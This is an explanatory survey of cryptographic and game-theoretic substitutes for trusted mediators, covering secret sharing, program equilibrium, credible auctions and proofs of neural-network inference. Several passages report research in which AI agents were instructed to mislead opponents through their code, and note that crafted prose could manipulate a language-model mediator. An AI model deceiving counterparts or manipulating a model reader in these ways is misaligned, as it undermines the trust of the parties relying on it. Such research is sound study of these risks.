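In the example, the calculation fails if one firm drops out, because the others need all three shares. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme needs only *m* of the *n* shares. The owner of a secret picks a random polynomial of degree *m* − 1 whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives party *i* its value at *i*. With *m* = 2, the polynomial is a line. If the secret is 7 and the slope is 4, the three shares are 11, 15 and 19. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, while one share alone is compatible with every possible secret.

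*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) reviews what these protocols guarantee. If fewer than a third of the parties are dishonest, the dishonest ones can neither learn the others' secrets nor stop the others from getting the right answer, however much computing power they have. If everyone can also broadcast, so that all parties are sure to hear the same message, the protocol tolerates any dishonest minority, with a small chance of error. Cryptography can protect the secrets even if only one party is honest, but a dishonest majority can still quit as soon as it has the result.

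All these guarantees hold only if the number of colluding parties stays below a limit. Any *m* holders of Shamir's shares can pool them to read the secret, and the protocol's messages will not show that they did. In the language of credible mechanisms, pooling shares is a safe deviation. A regulator could search ITG's records for evidence of its secret trading desk, but two parties who compare shares over the phone may leave no record.

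### When each party would rather stay silent

Firm C can cheat in the addition by announcing 14 instead of 74. The other two then calculate a total of 7, while C, which knows its true figure, gets 67. Cryptographers usually treat each party as either honest or dishonest and assume a limit on the number of dishonest parties. But if each firm wants to be the only one to know the total, all three have a reason to cheat.

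Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, studied players who want first to learn a secret and second for as few others as possible to learn it. Suppose three players each hold one share of the secret, need all three shares to recover it, and are supposed to send their shares to each other simultaneously. An honest issuer has signed the shares, so no one can fake one. A player's own message can't affect what she receives, but it can help the others learn the secret. Staying silent is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better. If all three reason this way, no one learns the secret.

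Adding more rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which is the last. No one sends anything useful in the last round, so no one has a reason to send anything useful in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague proved that every protocol with a known time limit fails for this reason, which included all the standard protocols for multiparty computation.

Their solution was to make the end unpredictable. In the first version, each player tosses a coin and sends a share only on heads. The players then reveal their coins, and if anyone tossed heads but sent nothing, the others stop for good. A player who withholds a share after tossing heads learns the secret alone if both other players tossed heads, which has probability 1/4. Otherwise the others catch the cheat and no one learns the secret. If learning the secret together is worth 1 and not learning it is worth 0, a player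 gains by cheating only if learning it alone is worth more than 4.

This version fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the player who tossed tails receives two shares, can reconstruct the secret with their own, and has no reason to continue. Halpern and Teague therefore have the players first exchange scrambled bits that reveal only whether the number of heads is odd. A player sends a share if it is odd and their own coin shows heads, so either one player sends or all three do. The coins must now favour tails. If learning the secret alone is worth 10, the chance of heads must be below 1/4, and even at 1/4 all three coins land heads only about once in 64 rounds. The issuer also has to hand out fresh shares each round, so the players still depend on a trusted outsider.

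Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, needed the issuer only once. In each round of their protocol, the players receive new shares, which encode the real secret with probability α and a dummy value otherwise. They can't tell which until they have pooled the shares. If the value is a dummy, they go on to another round, and if a share is missing or false, they stop. Let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the most that player *i* could get from any outcome. Honesty is best if, for every player,

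$$\alpha \le \frac{u_i(\text{all learn}) - u_i(\text{none learn})}{m_i - u_i(\text{none learn})}.$$

With values of 1, 0 and 10, α can be 1/10, so the protocol takes ten rounds on average. If reconstructing the secret requires all *n* shares, even *n* − 1 of the *n* players can't gain by colluding. The players can produce the new shares themselves by multiparty computation, since the shares are worthless to anyone until the players pool them.

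Whoever sets α has to know how much each player would value being the only one to learn the secret. If a player values this at 20 and α is 1/10, that player gets an average of 2 from cheating and 1 from honesty.

The protocol also can't make anyone enter their true secret. Firm C could claim a loss of 35 instead of 25, hear a total of 77, and subtract 10 to get the true total. The same lie would work against a mediator such as a pricing service, so Abraham and colleagues promise to compute only functions for which players would have told a mediator the truth.

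### How many players it takes

Abraham and colleagues then asked when players can reproduce the equilibrium of any game with a mediator by talking to each other instead. They allow up to *k* players to collude for gain and up to *t* others to do anything, because their computers are faulty, they are malicious or they want something unusual. Players in the second group are common. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared nothing, as self-interest predicts, but the most active 1% of hosts provided nearly half of all responses.

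A strategy is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* players can gain by deviating together. It is *t*-immune if no group *T* of up to *t* players can hurt anyone else, whatever they do. Writing σ for everyone's prescribed strategy and τ for what the group does instead, this means that for every player *i* outside *T*,

$$u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \ge u_i(\sigma).$$

A (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium is *t*-immune, and stays *k*-resilient whatever the *t* unpredictable players do. If a game with a mediator has such an equilibrium, the players can reproduce it by talking under any of the following conditions, which combine the results of 2006 and 2007:

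| Number of players | Extra assumptions | Minimum *n* if *k* = *t* = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | None | 7 | Exact, with a fixed time limit |
| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | A punishment and known payoffs | 6 | Exact, with no fixed time limit |
| *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | Broadcast | 5 | Approximate |
| *n* > *k* + 3*t* | Cryptography | 5 | Approximate, and may be slow |
| *n* > *k* + *t* | Cryptography and a key registry | 3 | Approximate, and may be slow |

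"Approximate" means that players can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating, where the designer chooses ε. A punishment is a way for the remaining players to leave any *k* + *t* others worse off than in the equilibrium. In secret sharing, they can do this by stopping the exchange. A key registry, or public-key infrastructure, records which digital signature belongs to whom.

To see why signatures help, suppose Ann tells Bob to attack, and Cy tells Bob that Ann ordered a retreat. Bob can't tell whether Ann gave conflicting orders or Cy invented one. If Ann signs her orders, Cy can't forge them. This is a form of the Byzantine agreement problem. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) explains that without signatures, honest parties can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of all parties are faulty.

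The 2007 work proved matching limits. With 3*k* + 3*t* or fewer players, talk can't replace the mediator in some games unless the players know one another's payoffs and have a punishment, and even then they can't set a fixed time limit. With 2*k* + 3*t* or fewer, punishments and known payoffs aren't enough, even for an approximate result. With 2*k* + 2*t* or fewer, broadcast isn't enough either. Cryptography can still help, but its running time must depend on the players' payoffs and, without a punishment, also on ε. With *k* + 3*t* or fewer, cryptography fails without a registry. These limits come from specially constructed games, so players in a particular game may need less.

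The proof about time limits resembles the argument about silent players. A protocol with a fixed end has a last round in which someone still lacks the answer. Everyone sends messages at once in that round, so a player who sends a false one still receives whatever they need, and the others have no later round in which to punish them. Abraham and colleagues point out that two earlier protocols by economists had fixed time limits and so couldn't work in general.

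All the conditions in the table assume that messages arrive on time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, players can't tell whether someone is silent or has a slow connection. Halpern and Teague believed that rational secret sharing would then be impossible. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) shows that talk can replace a mediator in some such networks, though it takes more players. One of its results requires *n* > 3*k* + 4*t*.

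The conditions also assume that each player is a separate party. Without extra assumptions, a protocol among ten players can tolerate at most three who collude or misbehave, so one owner with four identities could break it. A registry that checks identities would help, but the players would then have to trust it. Abraham and colleagues concede that they have "essentially shifted from trusting the mediator to trusting the PKI", meaning the registry, but argue that people may still prefer this to trusting an intermediary. The registry has less power than a mediator because it never sees the players' secrets, though it could issue a false key that lets someone impersonate a player.

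### Two players

Two players can't replace a mediator in general without cryptography. If a player might cheat alone for gain, then *k* = 1 and *t* = 0, and every method in the table that doesn't use cryptography needs at least three players. With cryptography, two self-interested players can get an approximate result. They have no guarantee against a partner who will accept a loss to hurt them, because *k* = *t* = 1 requires at least three players even with a registry.

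Halpern and Teague had claimed that two players could never share a secret rationally. Their argument assumed that a player must know when they are sending a useful share, but the 2006 work shows that in a protocol with dummy rounds, they don't. The 2006 work also solves a version of the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, and each would prefer that the other didn't find out.

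Punishments are less reliable with two players, because the one who carries out the punishment may suffer too. In Aumann's three-action game, column could threaten to play "right" if row quits the protocol, which would limit row's payoff to 3, compared with an average of 5 under the mediator. But row would answer with "centre", leaving column with 0, when column could get 4 by playing "middle". Row therefore has little reason to believe the threat. A threat to play "middle" would be more credible, because "centre" and "middle" are best replies to each other and give both players 4.

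In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen designed a two-player protocol that doesn't rely on empty threats. It works for lotteries over Nash equilibria, provided no other such lottery is better for both players. A fair coin toss for who goes first in the stop-light game qualifies, but Aumann's lottery doesn't because it sometimes picks top-left, where either player would gain by switching alone.

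### Advice without execution

These protocols replace a mediator that gives advice. As Abraham and colleagues define it, the mediator sends each player a message, and the players then choose their own actions. Talk among the players can therefore reproduce a correlated equilibrium, or a communication equilibrium, in which players first report private information.

Exchanging messages among the players can't reproduce the mediator that solves the prisoner's dilemma, because that mediator acts for the players instead of advising them. Similarly, bidders could compute the winner and price of an auction without an auctioneer seeing their bids, but the protocol couldn't make the seller hand over the item or the winner pay. If the action is a digital message, such as an order to a bank, the players could split the signing key so that neither could send the message alone, but they would still need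 the bank to honour the signature.

A mediator can also stop players from talking to each other, which a protocol made of conversations can't do. Suppose one player can either pass, for a payoff of 1, or guess another player's secret bit, for 5 if right and −5 if wrong. A blind guess averages 0, so the player passes. But if the other player privately reveals the bit, the first player can safely guess. Abraham and colleagues therefore count an equilibrium as resilient only if it survives private conversations within the coalition, and their theorems don't cover equilibria that fail this test.

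### Programs that read each other

Players can commit without a mediator by submitting programs that act for them. In Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), each program reads the other's source code before choosing. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it in the prisoner's dilemma, each gets a payoff of 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

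Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space makes both programs defect. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Although each program's choice then depends on the other's, two such programs can both cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, and a proof of it would make them do so. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes software that writes such proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, for pairs of programs.

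Oesterheld (2019) published another approach, which uses simulation. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Because ε is above zero, two such programs don't simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.05, the simulations go about 20 levels deep on average. Against this program, one that always defects gets a payoff of 3 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.1, so it does worse than one that cooperates.

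Something must still run the programs as written, because a player could otherwise show one program and run another, or rewrite their own after reading the rival's. Whatever prevents this does part of a mediator's job, although it doesn't choose a rule of its own or make random draws.

Reading code is also hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

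Language models are better at this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested them on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved the accuracy of weaker models. Mistral Small scored 80% with it and 40% without it, which is worse than random guessing.

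Even imperfect reading of code might deter cheats. If a reader mistook a defector for a cooperator 12% of the time, the defector would average 1.24 in the one-round game, well below the 2 it could get by cooperating. But the test programs came from a public library and weren't written to fool anyone. A rival could search for code that a particular model misreads.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some had instructions to mislead opponents through their code where this would help. Only these agents used feints, yet they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, but the same model wrote the programs on both sides, and a strong model might be better at deceiving a weak one.

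In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model reads them and carries out their conditions. The model has no strategy of its own, but it is again a third party whose reading the players have to trust. Someone could write a strategy that manipulates it, just as a party to a dispute might manipulate a language-model mediator.

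### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Program equilibrium in its original form assumes that players know one another's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends it to players with private information. Each player submits a device that determines both the player's action and who learns the player's private information, depending on the devices the others submit.

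They illustrate the need for this with a territorial dispute between two countries. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so it expects 0.6 or 0.2 from fighting. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong. Country 1's best offer is 0.2, which a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one rejects, so the chance of war is 20%.

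A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, and a raid there would reduce its payoff by 0.3. Even if the inspection raised country 1's offer to 0.6, country 2 would end up with 0.3, so it prefers to fight. With conditional disclosure, country 2 can admit the inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to offer 0.7 and not to raid. Country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, instead of the 0.6 and 0.2 they expect from war when country 2 is strong.

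DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem says that such devices can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what the others could hold them to. Let *x<sub>j</sub>*(*t<sub>j</sub>*) be the payoff of player *j* with private information *t<sub>j</sub>*, and let τ<sub>−*j*</sub> be the others' joint punishment. The condition is that for some such punishment and every *t<sub>j</sub>*,

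$$x_j(t_j) \ge \max_{a_j} \mathbb{E}\left[u_j(t, (a_j, \tau_{-j})) \mid t_j\right].$$

In equilibrium, each device reveals its owner's information to every player who has submitted the expected device. If all players have, they play the agreed plan. If one hasn't, the others share their information only among themselves and carry out the punishment. A deviator who knew what the others knew might be able to make the punishment less severe.

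The theorem assumes disclosures that players can verify, a random signal that all of them trust, and devices that can respond to one another. It does not require that players have a reason to tell the truth. Hörner and colleagues' mediator had to walk out of some peace talks to stop weak countries from claiming to be strong. Here a weak country can't make that claim, because a disclosure always includes the truth. The improvement comes from verification, and a mediator with the same power to verify reports and bind the players could do equally well.

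The first version of these devices works only with exact matches, like programs that compare texts. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version based on simulation, which is slightly exploitable because each program sometimes discloses and cooperates unconditionally. If the highest payoff in the game is *ū*, a player can gain at most *ū*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1) by deviating, which is about 2% of *ū* when ε is 0.01. The programs must use a shared random signal to decide when to stop. Otherwise, with more than two players, the number of simulations could grow faster than the programs could finish them.

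A player who reveals source code may also reveal the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed outputs. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. They write that this requires no mediator, because the agents make all the strategic decisions. But the agents have to trust the box to keep their secrets and follow its rule, which is much of what they would need from a mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems lack the transparency and commitment their theorem requires, and that networks from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments.

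### Payments that enforce themselves

Players who can't read one another's code might still be able to pay each other to cooperate. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) propose promised payments that depend only on whether the recipient sticks to an agreed strategy. This rules out the trick in Jackson and Wilkie's example, where a player avoided contributing by promising to pay if they contributed. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player can promise the other between 1 and 2 for cooperating, since defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the cooperator's by 2.

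Liu and colleagues prove that such payments can support the outcome with the highest total payoff in any game made up of two-player interactions. However, the equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing the promise or the action alone, so a player might still gain by changing both.

An example shows the difference. A factory can rely on a supplier's custom part or use a standard one. If it relies on the custom part, a rival will pay the supplier 3 not to deliver. The factory's payoff comes first:

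| | Supplier delivers | Supplier accepts the rival's offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory relies on the custom part** | 2, 0 | −10, 3 |
| **Factory uses the standard part** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The best total is 2, in the top-left cell. To secure delivery, the factory has to promise the supplier 3, which leaves the factory with −1. If it made the promise but used the standard part, it would still owe the 3 for a delivered part and end up with −2. If it withdrew the promise but still relied on the custom part, the supplier would accept the rival's offer, and the factory would get −10. But if it promises nothing and uses the standard part, it gets 1. Like the firm that lied to its pricing service and then ignored the advice, the factory gains only by combining two deviations.

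Liu and colleagues close this gap by restoring a mediator, who combines the payments and actions into one binding offer that each player must accept or reject as a whole. The supplier no longer needs 3 to resist the rival, because accepting the offer binds it to deliver. The factory could pay the supplier 0.5, leaving the factory with 1.5 and the supplier with 0.5, compared with 1 and 0 without a deal. With this mediator, players in any finite game can sustain any outcome whose total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium.

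Even the version without a mediator needs someone to enforce the promises. Liu and colleagues suggest thinking of each payment as money held in escrow and released only after someone checks that the recipient complied. Whoever holds the escrow has to see what the recipient did, judge it correctly and not keep the money.

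## Cryptographic commitments and proofs that the rules were followed

Computation among the parties fails if too many of them collude, and in an online auction the operator can enrol as many fake bidders as it likes. Another approach keeps the operator but makes cheating unprofitable. A dishonest auctioneer can inflate the second-highest bid because it sees every bid before it sets the price. It would have less opportunity to cheat if it had to fix its own fake bids before seeing the real ones, and even less if it also had to prove afterwards that it had followed the rules.

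### Sealing a number

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The sender turns a value into a code, publishes the code, and later opens it by revealing the value. The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the value from the code, and binding if the sender can't open the code to a different value.

The Pedersen scheme, one common method, works as follows with small numbers. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. To seal the number 5, the sender picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 4, and publishes 2<sup>5</sup> × 3<sup>4</sup>, which leaves 16. Someone who sees the 16 learns nothing about the sealed number, because sealing a 6 with the random number 8 also gives 16, and so does every other value from 0 to 10 with the right random number. To open the seal, the sender reveals the 5 and the 4.

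A sender who could open the same seal in two ways could work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3. Here, trial and error quickly shows that it is the eighth power. With primes hundreds of digits long, no known method finds the power in a realistic time on an ordinary computer, though a large quantum computer could. The sender also must not choose the 3, because a sender who calculated it from a power of 2 would already know which power it was.

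Hiding and binding aren't enough for an auction. Multiplying the 16 by 12 undoes one factor of 2 and leaves 8, which is a valid seal for the number 4. An auctioneer could therefore turn a bidder's seal into one for a bid one unit lower without knowing either bid. Once the bidder opened the original seal, the auctioneer could open the altered one and charge the bidder almost the full bid. Auctions need commitments that resist this, called non-malleable commitments. Adding digital signatures to the Pedersen scheme is one way to get them.

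### Fake bids that stay sealed

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, used commitments to repair the second-price auction. They start with a simple version:

1. Each bidder seals a bid and sends it to the auctioneer, who forwards all the seals to all the bidders.
2. Each bidder opens their seal, and the auctioneer forwards the opened bids. The usual second-price rule then applies, with a reserve price.

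The auctioneer can still enter fake bids, but it has to seal them before it sees any real ones. If it also had to open them, a fake bid would only act as a higher reserve price. The rules already set the best reserve, so the auctioneer would gain nothing.

The auctioneer can seal a fake bid and never open it. The rules have to cover unopened bids, because honest bidders can lose their connections and vandals may bid to cause trouble. If the auction waited for every bid to be opened, any bidder could block it. If it started again, the auctioneer would already have seen some of the bids. The obvious rule is to ignore unopened bids, but it lets the auctioneer seal fake bids at many prices and open only the useful ones.

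Suppose the only real bidder has a value equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the reserve is 50. An honest auctioneer sells half the time and earns 25 on average. An auctioneer who seals fake bids at 51, 52 and so on up to 99 can open those below the real bid and collect nearly the full bid, earning about 37 on average.

Ferreira and Weinberg's repair is to take a deposit with every bid. Anyone who doesn't open their bid forfeits the deposit to the winner. They call the result the deferred revelation auction. The table shows how a deposit of 50 changes the auctioneer's income from a single fake bid of 75:

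| Real bid | Chance | Honest auctioneer | Fake bid, no deposit | Fake bid, deposit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 75 | 1/4 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Above 75 | 1/4 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| **Average** | | **25** | **31.25** | **18.75** |

In the middle row, the auctioneer needs to hide the fake bid to make a sale. Without a deposit, hiding it costs nothing. With the deposit, an auctioneer that hides the fake bid sells for 50 but pays 50 to the buyer, so it does no better than if it opened the bid and sold nothing.

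A deposit of 40 would be too small, because the auctioneer could profit by sealing a fake bid of 55. The auctioneer would earn 55 when the real bid was higher and 10 when the real bid fell between 50 and 55. That averages 25.25, slightly more than the auctioneer would earn by being honest.

The auction is also strategy-proof in a weaker sense than an ordinary second-price auction. Bidding truthfully is best whatever the others' values are, provided the others open their bids as instructed. A perverse bidder could seal an enormous bid and plan to refuse to open it only if a particular code appears among the seals. The others would then do better to send that code.

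### When deposits work

Deposits deter the auctioneer if very high values are rare enough. The relevant measure is the expression from the theory of optimal auctions, φ(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*). A distribution of values is α-strongly regular if, whenever *v*′ is at least *v*,

$$\varphi(v') - \varphi(v) \ge \alpha\,(v' - v).$$

When α is at least 1, very high values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. A deposit equal to the reserve price is then enough for any number of bidders. This covers evenly spread values, which have α = 2. When values have a known upper limit, a deposit just above it works for any distribution.

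When α is between 0 and 1 and there are several bidders, Ferreira and Weinberg can guarantee only that the auctioneer earns nearly as much by being honest as by the best form of cheating. For example, suppose the chance that a bidder's value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>, which makes α one half and the reserve price 1. With ten bidders, their formula requires a deposit of 160,000 to bring the auctioneer's honest earnings within 1% of the earnings from the best form of cheating.

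At α = 0, no deposit is large enough to deter the auctioneer from cheating. Suppose there is a single bidder whose value exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*, so that an honest auctioneer earns 1 on average, and let the deposit be 100. The auctioneer seals fake bids of 10,000 and 100 million. If the real bid is below both, it opens both and sells nothing. If the real bid is between them, it opens the lower one, forfeits 100 for hiding the other, and collects 10,000. If the real bid is above both, it opens both and collects 100 million. Each of the two kinds of sale adds about 1 to the auctioneer's average revenue, and it forfeits a deposit only about once in 10,000 auctions, so it earns about 1.99 on average. Adding more fake bids, spaced further apart, raises this average without limit. If the deposit is larger, the auctioneer can offset it by making the fake bids higher.

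### Public messages, rising deposits and several items

Part of the difficulty is that the auctioneer carries all the messages. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, describe how it can abuse this. At 10:00 the auctioneer tells bidder A that the deadline for sealed bids has passed, and gets A to open their bid. It then sends bidder B a sealed fake bid slightly higher than A's, and waits until 11:00 to tell B that the deadline has passed. If B's bid is higher still, B pays more than A offered. Neither bidder can detect this, because each has seen a plausible sequence of messages.

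If everyone broadcasts their messages, for example on a blockchain, all the bidders see the same seals and the same closing time. The auctioneer can still enter and hide fake bids, but it can't base them on real ones. Chitra and colleagues prove that the auction is then fully credible for every α above 0. For α between 0 and 1, a sufficient deposit with *n* bidders and reserve price *r* is

$$r\left[\frac{(n/\alpha)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\right]^{1/\alpha}.$$

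In the example with ten bidders and α = 1/2, this is 80 instead of 160,000. That is still 80 times the reserve price, and honest bidders must provide this money too. At α = 0, the auction fails even with broadcasting.

*Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) presents an ascending version that handles that case. Bidders first seal their bids. The auctioneer then asks whether each bid is above a rising threshold, and bidders who stay in must increase their deposits. When at most one remains, everyone opens their bid, and anyone who lied or won't open it forfeits their deposit to the winner. To sell to a real bidder who has quit, the auctioneer would have to refuse to open a fake bid that stayed in longer, and so forfeit its deposit. By then that deposit is larger than the real bidder's bid,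 so the sale would lose money.

The sealed bids determine the exact price, so the threshold can rise in large steps. Going from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 steps of 1 but only ten doublings. The average number of rounds is constant, but there is no fixed limit that holds in every case.

*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) uses a public ledger to extend both versions to several items. Selling several items gives the auctioneer more ways to cheat. With three items for sale, for example, it could announce four and make sure that one of its fake bidders wins the fourth. Ganesh and Zhang show that the earlier deposits are still enough if the sets of bidders who can win together form a matroid. In a matroid, if one such set is smaller than another, someone from the larger set can always be added to the smaller one, and they can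 all still win together. Identical items satisfy this condition, and so do separate quotas for different regions. Two plots of land don't if one bidder needs both and two others need one each, because neither of them can win alongside the first. The two-round auction is not credible outside matroids. Ganesh and Zhang also prove that for α of at least 1, no deposit smaller than the reserve price is enough, which fits the failure of the deposit of 40.

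Akbarpour and Li's trilemma, that no revenue-maximising auction can be static, strategy-proof and credible, survives all of this. These auctions change its assumptions:

| Auction | What changes | Rounds | Values covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and Weinberg | The auctioneer can't break seals, and bidders act twice | 2 | α of at least 1 |
| Chitra and colleagues | The same, and the auctioneer no longer controls who sees which message | 2 | α above 0 |
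| Essaidi and colleagues | The auctioneer can't break seals, and the number of rounds varies | Constant on average | Any with a finite best price |
| Ganesh and Zhang | Messages are public, with several items and bidders of different types | Either of the above | α above 0 in two rounds, or any with a finite best price |

None of these schemes needs an honest majority or identity checks, since the deposits deter the auctioneer however many names it uses. But they don't keep bids private. Every bidder sees every opened bid, which spectrum authorities in several countries have chosen not to allow.

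### Proving something without revealing why

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a seller wants to show that she knows which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, without revealing that it is the seventh. She picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 5, and sends the buyer the remainder of 2<sup>5</sup> divided by 23, which is 9. The buyer then tosses a coin.

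On heads, she reveals the 5, and the buyer checks that 2<sup>5</sup> leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. On tails, she adds her two numbers to get 12, subtracts 11 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, and reveals the result, 1. The buyer checks that 9 × 13 leaves the same remainder as 2<sup>1</sup>, which is 2.

A seller who didn't know the secret could prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, so the buyer would catch her half the time. After 20 repetitions, her chance of never being caught is below one in a million. The buyer never sees both the random number and the sum, and either one alone looks random, so the buyer learns nothing about the 7.

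### Rules that stay hidden

The mediators discussed so far announce their rules, and an announced rule can reveal its author's secrets. If buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a seller's most profitable price is halfway between 100 and her cost, so a price of 70 reveals a cost of 40. Sellers have traditionally hidden a price, while still being bound by it, by leaving it with a trusted third party. The poet Goethe did this when selling a work to his publisher. He gave the secret price to his lawyer, but the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then bid exactly that amount.

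*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) replaces the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs. In its simplest example, a seller commits to a price by sealing each of its binary digits. She seals a 0 as a random power of one public number and a 1 as a random power of another. To prove that a digit is 1, she proves that she knows which power of the second number the sealed value is, much as in the example with 13. A known extension lets her prove that at least one of several digits is 1 without showing which.

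Suppose the price is 6, or 110 in binary, and the buyer reports a value of 4. To show that 4 is too low, the seller has to prove that the price is at least 5, or 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. She proves those two facts, and the buyer learns that the price is 5, 6 or 7 but not which. If the buyer had reported 6 or more, she would have opened her commitment to the price and sold at 6.

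The general method covers any rule that a computer can carry out:

1. The designer seals a description of the rule and proves that it has the promised properties, such as giving participants no reason to lie.
2. The participants report their private information.
3. The designer announces the outcome and proves that the sealed rule produces it from those reports.

The proof in the first step matters when a hidden rule could reward lying. In another of the paper's examples, a seller charges one price for a 50% chance of getting an item and a second price for the other 50%. The buyer gets the first half only if half their value covers the first price, and the second half only if it also covers the second price. Suppose the prices are 40 and 10. An honest buyer with a value of 60 gets nothing, since 30 is less than 40. By claiming 80, the buyer gets the item for certain and pays 50. Honesty is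 safe only if the first price is no higher than the second, so the seller proves this while keeping both prices sealed.

With Canetti and colleagues' method, the designer can also prove that a lottery was fair. The designer commits to a secret random number and each participant then adds one of their own, so nobody can rig the draw, as in Kalai and colleagues' lottery. A mediator that drew its recommendations this way could not sell a small bias in the odds, unlike the operator of the traffic light.

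Canetti and colleagues' method keeps the designer's secrets from the participants, but the designer still sees every participant's report in full and can use a buyer's reported value when setting the next price. Earlier cryptographic auctions hide bids from the operator, but they add steps in which participants can make threats or misbehave. Canetti and colleagues' proof also takes the reports as given, so it can't show that a rival bid came from a real person.

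This method still requires some trust. Nobody can be allowed to know how the two public numbers are related, so the participants need a way to choose them at random that nobody can rig. Most people would also have to rely on software they can't check. Canetti and colleagues compare this to the lock icon in a web browser, which people trust because a reputable company wrote the code and independent experts examined it. Unlike Goethe's lawyer, a company that writes such software never receives the secret.

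### Proving what a neural network computed

Canetti and colleagues' simple examples need so little computing that they could run on a smartwatch. A mediator whose rule is a neural network is much harder to verify. Its operator could advertise one model but run another that is cheaper or trained to favour a client, and the parties would see only the answers. To rule this out, the operator can commit to the model's parameters and attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it from the given input.

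In 2023 Sun and colleagues cited a slowdown of 10 to 20 times from producing proofs for networks about the size of GPT-2 or the image classifier MobileNet. The slowdown is usually greater for larger language models on AI chips. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report slowdowns of 24 to about 1,000 times from earlier work, and they measured 249 to 341 times for one layer of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. AI chips are fast because they work with imprecise 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas the proofs use exact arithmetic on numbers of up to about 256 bits and have to account for every intermediate value.

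Actual proving times vary enormously with the method. *ZKTorch* (2025) presents a general tool that can handle many types of network, and *DiFR* (2025) cites its speed as evidence that such proofs were impractical. The specialised prover zkLLM is much faster, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses it as a baseline. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tests a third system on the GPT-2 family. A token is a word or part of one:

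| Model | What was proved | Proving time | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (ZKTorch) | 1 token | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (zkLLM) | One full run | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters (zkLLM) | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
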